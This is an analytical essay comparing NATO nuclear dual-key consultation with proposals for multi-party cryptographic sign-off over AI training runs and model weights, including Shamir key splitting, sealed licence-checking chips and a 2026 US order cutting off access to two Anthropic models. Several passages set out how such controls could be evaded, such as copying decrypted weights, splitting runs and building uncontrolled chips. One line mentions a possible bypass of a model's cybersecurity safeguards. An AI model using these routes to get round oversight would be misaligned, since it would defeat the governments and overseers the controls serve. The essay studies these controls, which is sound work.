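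In 1968 NATO's staff sent members a questionnaire on who would decide on nuclear use and how, which the United States chose not to answer. The other allies agreed that they should be able to express their views, but that the nuclear power would make the final decision and unanimity was not the goal. American officials opposed outright a Canadian and British proposal to let the allies veto use even after the president had released the weapons. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told a NATO meeting that "the development of a collective view" was not an objective of consultation.

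### Rehearsing the decision

NATO practised consultation in the WINTEX exercises, in which civilian officials and military staffs worked through a crisis. In the 1975 exercise, SACEUR and his Atlantic counterpart sent warning messages, codenamed Whiskey, and then release requests, codenamed Romeo. These went to the Defence Planning Committee, which handled such matters after France left NATO's military command. The Military Committee gave advice, national capitals sent instructions, and the secretary general passed the resulting views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet considered the requests.

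American officials worried about how long the messages took to reach the committee and the capitals. The warning messages were meant to save time by getting governments to consider the question before a request arrived. But commanders might still need an answer faster than ministers could meet, read the case and agree on a reply.

Real ministers were also often absent from the exercises. West Germany's ambassador complained that his country had taken part at a high level in 1975 but others had not. After the 1977 exercise, American assessors warned that players tended to skip the major decisions involved in taking 15 nations to war at once. No political authorities took part in Able Archer, a purely military NATO command exercise in 1983. Such exercises could test whether a request reached the right official, but not whether a prime minister would consent when an official was playing that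 role.

A participant in a 1968 exercise observed that staff officers worked to make the military situation look desperate enough to win approval. A government deciding whether to consent would have relied heavily on an account written by the people who wanted it to agree.

WINTEX ended in the late 1980s. Kamp (2025) complains in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* that its present counterpart, Steadfast Noon, covers handling the bombs and loading the aircraft but omits the political side completely.

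### Whether more vetoes weaken deterrence

American officials wanted to keep the decision for themselves, but they also argued that sharing it would weaken deterrence, which depends on what an enemy expects. A 1958 US defence paper stated that NATO must not appear to give its council, or any one member, a veto over using force. If fifteen governments each had a 95% chance of agreeing in time, there would be a less than 50% chance that all of them would, and Moscow could make the same estimate.

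Washington feared that consultation would be slow and that an enemy might deliberately disrupt it. A 1969 American position paper warned that if NATO had to consult through a single channel, an enemy might try to paralyse the alliance by destroying that channel. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird added that detailed procedures could tempt the Soviet Union to test NATO's resolve. An attacker might also try to frighten the most hesitant member into refusing consent.

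West Germany preferred a quick decision because a delayed nuclear response could mean fighting, and then nuclear explosions, deep inside the country. German officials accepted that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make deterrence less credible, and saw advantages in leaving the authority in Washington. They wanted influence over the American decision without giving every other ally the power to block it. In the 1950s, some in the Danish government feared that if the public knew Denmark could influence the decision, voters would press it to prevent any nuclear use.

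The allies argued for a say in nuclear use because their own people would be among the dead. In 1954 Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, summed up the demand as "No annihilation without consultation". The allies could not assume that Washington would weigh their survival as they did, because American and European interests differed in practice. According to Kamp, American planners feared retaliation if they struck the Soviet Union, so they put off doing so in their plans and favoured targets in Eastern Europe or even on allied soil. Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union itself, so that the superpowers could not fight their war on European soil and emerge largely unharmed.

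Excluding the allies could weaken deterrence too. Article 5 lets each member choose what help to give, so NATO's plans depended on governments that were free to withhold their forces. President Eisenhower conceded that the United States could not wholly disregard British views on using the weapons and bases if the British were to fight alongside it. He made an exception for a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, when Washington would have to act at once.

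The objection to vetoes is most convincing in that exception. It has less force against a single host's veto over weapons on its own soil, since the United States could use weapons based elsewhere. British ministers answered in 1983 that these alternatives were not equivalent. If the only weapons able to reach the Soviet Union were in America, a president might hesitate to use them for fear of retaliation against American cities. A host's refusal would then leave him with a harder choice, though he would still have weapons.

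The need for speed is also a weaker argument against consultation than it was during the Cold War. Kamp thinks Russia could not overrun Europe as quickly as the Warsaw Pact threatened to, so there should be time to consult the states most affected. He still regards vetoes and majority decisions as "inconceivable".

### Knorr's five votes

Most of these arguments concern an ally's power to stop a strike, but a scheme proposed by the strategist Klaus Knorr in 1963 could also have let allies start one. Under his scheme for a planned NATO force of medium-range missiles, all 15 members would make decisions by consensus in peacetime. In war, five of them would decide on nuclear use by majority vote. Two of the five would be the nuclear powers, the United States and Britain.

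Of the ten possible three-member majorities among the five members, one contains neither nuclear power. The three non-nuclear members could thus have outvoted both countries that owned the nuclear weapons and authorized their use. This removed the American veto, which was the scheme's attraction for Europeans who doubted American resolve.

Michaels calls the voting system scarcely credible. A president who had lost the vote would have had to release American warheads for a war he opposed, knowing that the Soviet Union might retaliate against the United States. He could have refused, and an enemy would have expected him to. The system also would not have protected a host country, since a majority could have approved a strike from its territory over its objection.

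After retiring as SACEUR, Norstad suggested a similar council that would decide by majority but let a dissenting member withhold its nuclear forces, except those already committed to NATO. That right would have restored most of the American veto. NATO gave up on shared missile forces by the mid-1960s and turned to consultation, creating the Nuclear Planning Group for this purpose in 1966.

### Who must approve a mission now

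Recent official statements seem to give allies more say over nuclear use than they had in the Cold War. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, updated in May 2026, states that the group decides by consensus and that every ally except France belongs to it. In June 2025, Maria Eagle, a British defence minister, was asked whether Britain's new F-35As would be under a dual key. She replied that any deployment under the NATO mission needed the agreement of the group's 31 members, and that Britain could always decide not to take part (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear-certified Aircraft Procurement Debate*, 2025).

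Her colleague Luke Pollard gave a similar answer in Parallel Parliament's *F-35 Aircraft* (2025). He said SACEUR would command the mission once the planning group had authorized it, and the prime minister would decide whether Britain participated. Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025) lists three approvals for British use: the planning group, the US president and the British prime minister. PISM's *The United Kingdom Returns to Nuclear Sharing with the US* describes a joint operation as needing the agreement of every ally except France.

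Taken literally, this would give 31 governments a veto over a NATO nuclear mission. A host could block a strike flown by another ally, and so could a member with no bombs or nuclear-capable aircraft. The United States rejected that arrangement in the 1960s, and Michaels notes that the planning group was then a peacetime body with no substantive role in wartime decisions. Kamp, writing after the British statements, still says that only the nuclear powers make the final decision.

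NATO's policy page does not resolve the conflict. It states that allies keep "political control" of all aspects of nuclear decision-making, and also that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe. It does not list the approvals a strike would need or mention a veto for the host. The two claims could be reconciled if consensus is required only for missions under NATO's authority, and American control covers anything the United States might do outside it. On that reading, a host that objected could block the alliance's approval and withhold its own aircraft, but American weapons based elsewhere would still be available to the president.

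## Nuclear controls as a precedent for multi-party sign-off over AI

Several researchers have proposed giving governments or other institutions a joint say over the most powerful AI systems, much as a host government has a say over a shared nuclear strike. Most of these proposals concern training, the computation that produces a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and can last for months. The result is a set of numbers called weights, which anyone with enough chips can run. Under multiparty control, the chips would need cryptographic approval from several parties to start a large training run or to run a finished model.

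### The precedents that AI authors cite

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an early statement of the idea of multi-party sign-off over AI. It calls the idea speculative and says only extreme scenarios might justify it. It cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, describing them as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon.

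That description fits the two-person rule better than a coded lock, which opens for anyone who has the code, even a lone custodian.

The confusion matters because PALs strengthened only the American half of dual-key control. The closest AI equivalent of a PAL is remote enforcement, a different idea in the same paper, in which a regulator periodically renews a chip's digital licence and the chip slows down or stops if the licence is not renewed. A training run that needs signatures from separate governments is more like the Thor missile, which had British and American keys.

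Later authors cite other precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) treat joint approval as a feature of chips. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) applies it to the weights of trained models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses whether engineers could build a joint-approval mechanism.

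| Source | What needs joint approval | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | A large training job | PALs |
| Belfield | A large training run | No weapon control; the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency for the surrounding institutions |
| Petrie and colleagues | A licence to use chips for certain work | None for the licence |
| Forethought | Decryption of a model's weights | Intelsat, an international satellite organization |
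| Ansari | A large training run | The two-person rule in nuclear launches |

None of them cites NATO's dual-key arrangement as a precedent for joint approval. Ansari's comparison is also loose, since the two officers in a missile silo serve one president and the signatories to a training run would not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", but not dual-key control.

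### Signing a training run

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private. Anyone with the other, public key can check that the signer approved a particular file and that nobody has changed it since. Joint approval of a training run could work as follows:

1. The developer writes a file that specifies the planned run, including its program and the amount of computation.
2. The developer sends the file to the signatories with evidence about the risks. Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body for this role.
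3. Each signatory that approves signs the file with its private key.
4. The chips, which store the public keys, check the signatures and compare the job with the signed file.
5. If a signature is missing or the job does not match, the chips refuse to start.

Sastry and colleagues would require every party to sign, which gives each one a veto. Petrie and colleagues also consider a quorum rule, which requires approval by a majority of governments, and a rule that requires a licence from only one government in a group. Under the single-licence rule, no government could stop a run that another was willing to license.

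Belfield describes multiparty control as "akin to distributing a veto", but values it for discouraging smuggling. He would have an international agreement require it, among other features, in advanced chips, so that a diverted chip would be useless without the necessary approvals. In that role it does resemble a permissive action link (PAL), which makes a stolen weapon hard to use.

Petrie and colleagues give the most detailed account of the hardware. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in or out of the chip. This processor could block any run that lacked the right licence, and the device would erase its secret keys if someone broke into the enclosure. Licences would also expire. A chip's owner could intercept a message telling the chip to stop but could not forge a licence renewal, so governments could withdraw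 consent by declining to sign one.

Nobody has built such a system for joint approval. In April 2026 Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and put multiparty control of training runs in the lowest of four classes, "speculative", which is for ideas without a clear path to implementation. The open problems include how to choose the signatories, how they should manage their keys, and what happens when one does not respond. An attack on one signatory's offices could block every run if silence counts as refusal, and would remove that signatory's veto if silence counts as consent after a deadline.

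Some of the parts are closer to use. Nvidia's H100 chip already checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature. Ansari thinks licence-checking chips need research and development but no longer counts them as speculative. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their device is feasible, though they expect strong physical security to take several years. Checking signatures is routine cryptography, but it is much harder to make a chip that a hostile state cannot alter in its own laboratory.

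### Splitting the key to a model's weights

A January 2026 proposal from Forethought, a research organization, describes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the AI's weights so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of these members, or six of the nine, to act together.

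A version with footnotes, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for dividing a secret. In practice the project would divide the short decryption key and leave the huge file of weights whole:

1. The project encrypts the weights, splits the key into nine shares, gives one to each member, and destroys the original key and any unencrypted copies.
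2. When someone asks to use the model, each government decides whether to submit its share.
3. Once six shares arrive, a computer reconstructs the key and decrypts the weights.
4. A data centre loads the weights and runs the model.

The method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 (real keys are far larger numbers), and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The states receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two can work out the line and find f(0) = 7. A single state learns nothing about the key, because every value from 0 to 10 fits its one point equally well. For a six-of-nine rule, the project would use a random polynomial of degree five, which takes at least six points to determine.

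Forethought wants this rule to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Washington would need five partners to decrypt the weights, and any four members could block it. But six of the other eight could decrypt them without Washington. The project's voting rules would not allow this, because major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the United States would hold 52%. The treaty would therefore give the United States a veto that the cryptography would not enforce. In nuclear sharing, the United States has both a legal veto over its bombs and the codes to enforce it.

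The encryption protects the weights only until the members agree to use them. An ordinary data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and its operator could then save a copy. Six governments might approve a three-month trial in the United States, where half of the project's computing capacity would be. If the operator copied the weights on the first day, the governments could not disable the copy by refusing later requests. Someone who kept the reconstructed key and the encrypted file could also decrypt the weights again without approval. A nuclear release is more limited, because handing an ally one bomb does not let it make another.

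Forethought would also give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. These could stop the project's own machines, but not a copy of the AI running elsewhere. According to the footnotes, the United States might not accept the switches, and each member could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The author has also become less sure that an international project is desirable.

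Petrie and colleagues would deal with copying by never letting unencrypted weights leave the sealed devices. A device would encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices could read them. Those devices would need current licences, so the model could keep running only if governments kept consenting. This is a good answer if the devices' enclosures hold, but a single break-in could release a permanent copy. Petrie and colleagues accept that outsiders could improve or combine any weights that left the system unencrypted. They doubt that this would help more than about ten times more computing power would, and recommend cautious limits on which models may leave.

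### Two people inside one company

Companies can also split control of weights among their own staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for protecting leading models from the most capable state attackers. Its "dual authorization" rule, taken from the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, requires two authorized people to approve a sensitive command. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. The catalogue also advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

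Dual authorization, which the catalogue also calls "two-person control", is a two-person rule rather than a form of dual-key control. Both people answer to the same company, so if its management ordered them to start a dangerous training run, the rule would give no outside party a way to object. A company could enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between the two employees, much as Forethought would split one among nine states. The mathematics can be the same in both cases, but Forethought's scheme is closer to dual-key control because the holders answer to different authorities.

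The draft also includes a physical defence against copying, a cap on how fast data can leave the enclave that holds the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to get out. Such a cap could also help an international project, provided its members could check that nobody had removed it.

### The access order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic began giving European organizations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model able to find and exploit flaws in software. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, recounts how the US Commerce Department cut them off ten days later.

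The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic said it could not be sure of complying without a complete shutoff.

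The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. By Anthropic's account, as summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export control law unprecedented, because the department had applied rules on transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

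The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

European governments had no part in this process. Anthropic could also have withdrawn the models, so two parties could stop access, but only one of them was a government. A NATO country that hosts nuclear weapons can at least ground its own pilots, while Europeans who relied on Mythos 5 could neither keep it running nor insist on being consulted.

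The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights. If NATO had held its own copy, a letter to Anthropic would not have disabled that copy. The episode supports the claim by Petrie and colleagues that governments can withdraw consent from a model already in use, as long as the weights stay where someone can enforce the decision. Such a control can also be crude. The order was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans as well.

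Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that mid-sized countries should pool their chips, energy and researchers to build models of their own. Members would have guaranteed access to those models and a say in how they were trained. However, Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States. The plan is also closer to France's decision to build its own nuclear arsenal than to a second key for an American weapon.

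### A launch and a model in use

Critics of nuclear comparisons often point out that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that even when a policy does not transfer, an analogy can supply concepts and show what is likely to fail. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but a proposal to copy a particular control needs a closer match between nuclear weapons and AI. How close the match is depends on what the parties are approving.

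Time pressure is a weaker objection to joint approval for AI training runs than for nuclear use. Thor missile crews had a 15-minute countdown, whereas companies plan large training runs well in advance. Belfield points out that risk assessment is already part of that planning, so sharing it with a government should add little work. A wrongful refusal would usually mean delay, though that could be serious if a rival outside the agreement kept training.

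Once a model is in use, it may handle millions of requests a day, and governments could not sign each one. They would have to license whole classes of use in advance, and a chip cannot always identify the class of a request. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, where the chip cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

Continuous use also makes a veto more powerful. A NATO host that refuses to take part grounds its own aircraft, but a government that refused to renew a general operating licence could shut down data centres on which other countries' businesses depend. Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes could concentrate "enormous power" in each holder's hands and block useful advances. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a current licence could still do a basic set of permitted work, such as small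 computing jobs or running models already approved as safe. This would limit the damage one government could do, but it would be hard to correct a mistake in the basic set or withdraw a model that later proved dangerous.

Private ownership adds another party with its own interests. The governments in a dual-key arrangement own the weapons and aircraft and command the crews, whereas companies own most of the chips and models that AI signatories would try to control. A developer could avoid a limit by building one system from several smaller, separately trained models. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices could miss this, and suggest that regulators also look for large numbers of similar runs. Belfield would make access to new chips depend on compliance. Chips go out of date quickly, so a company or country that broke the rules would soon fall behind.

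Belfield's plan assumes that leading models will continue to need huge, concentrated clusters of chips, which is becoming less certain. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and Sastry and colleagues note that a given level of ability takes less computation each year. States that can make chips could also leave an agreement gradually by making chips without the controls. Those chips would provide a way around the signatories' refusal, just as American weapons based elsewhere provide a way around a NATO host's refusal.

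Signatories would probably all rely on evidence from the developer, so they may also make the same mistake, like two governments deceived by one false warning. Trade secrets make this worse by giving the developer good reason to reveal as little as possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without disclosing the data behind it. Petrie and colleagues propose tests on sealed hardware that hide the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer.

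If each government brought its own secret test, their judgments would be more independent than those of Cold War allies who relied on SACEUR's account of the battle. But the tests would still run on the same kind of device, so one flaw in it could mislead every government. The first approval would also rest largely on forecasts, because there is no finished model to test before training begins. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could require tests at regular intervals during training and halt training if the model passed a set level of capability. Governments would then have evidence from the model itself when deciding whether to let training continue.
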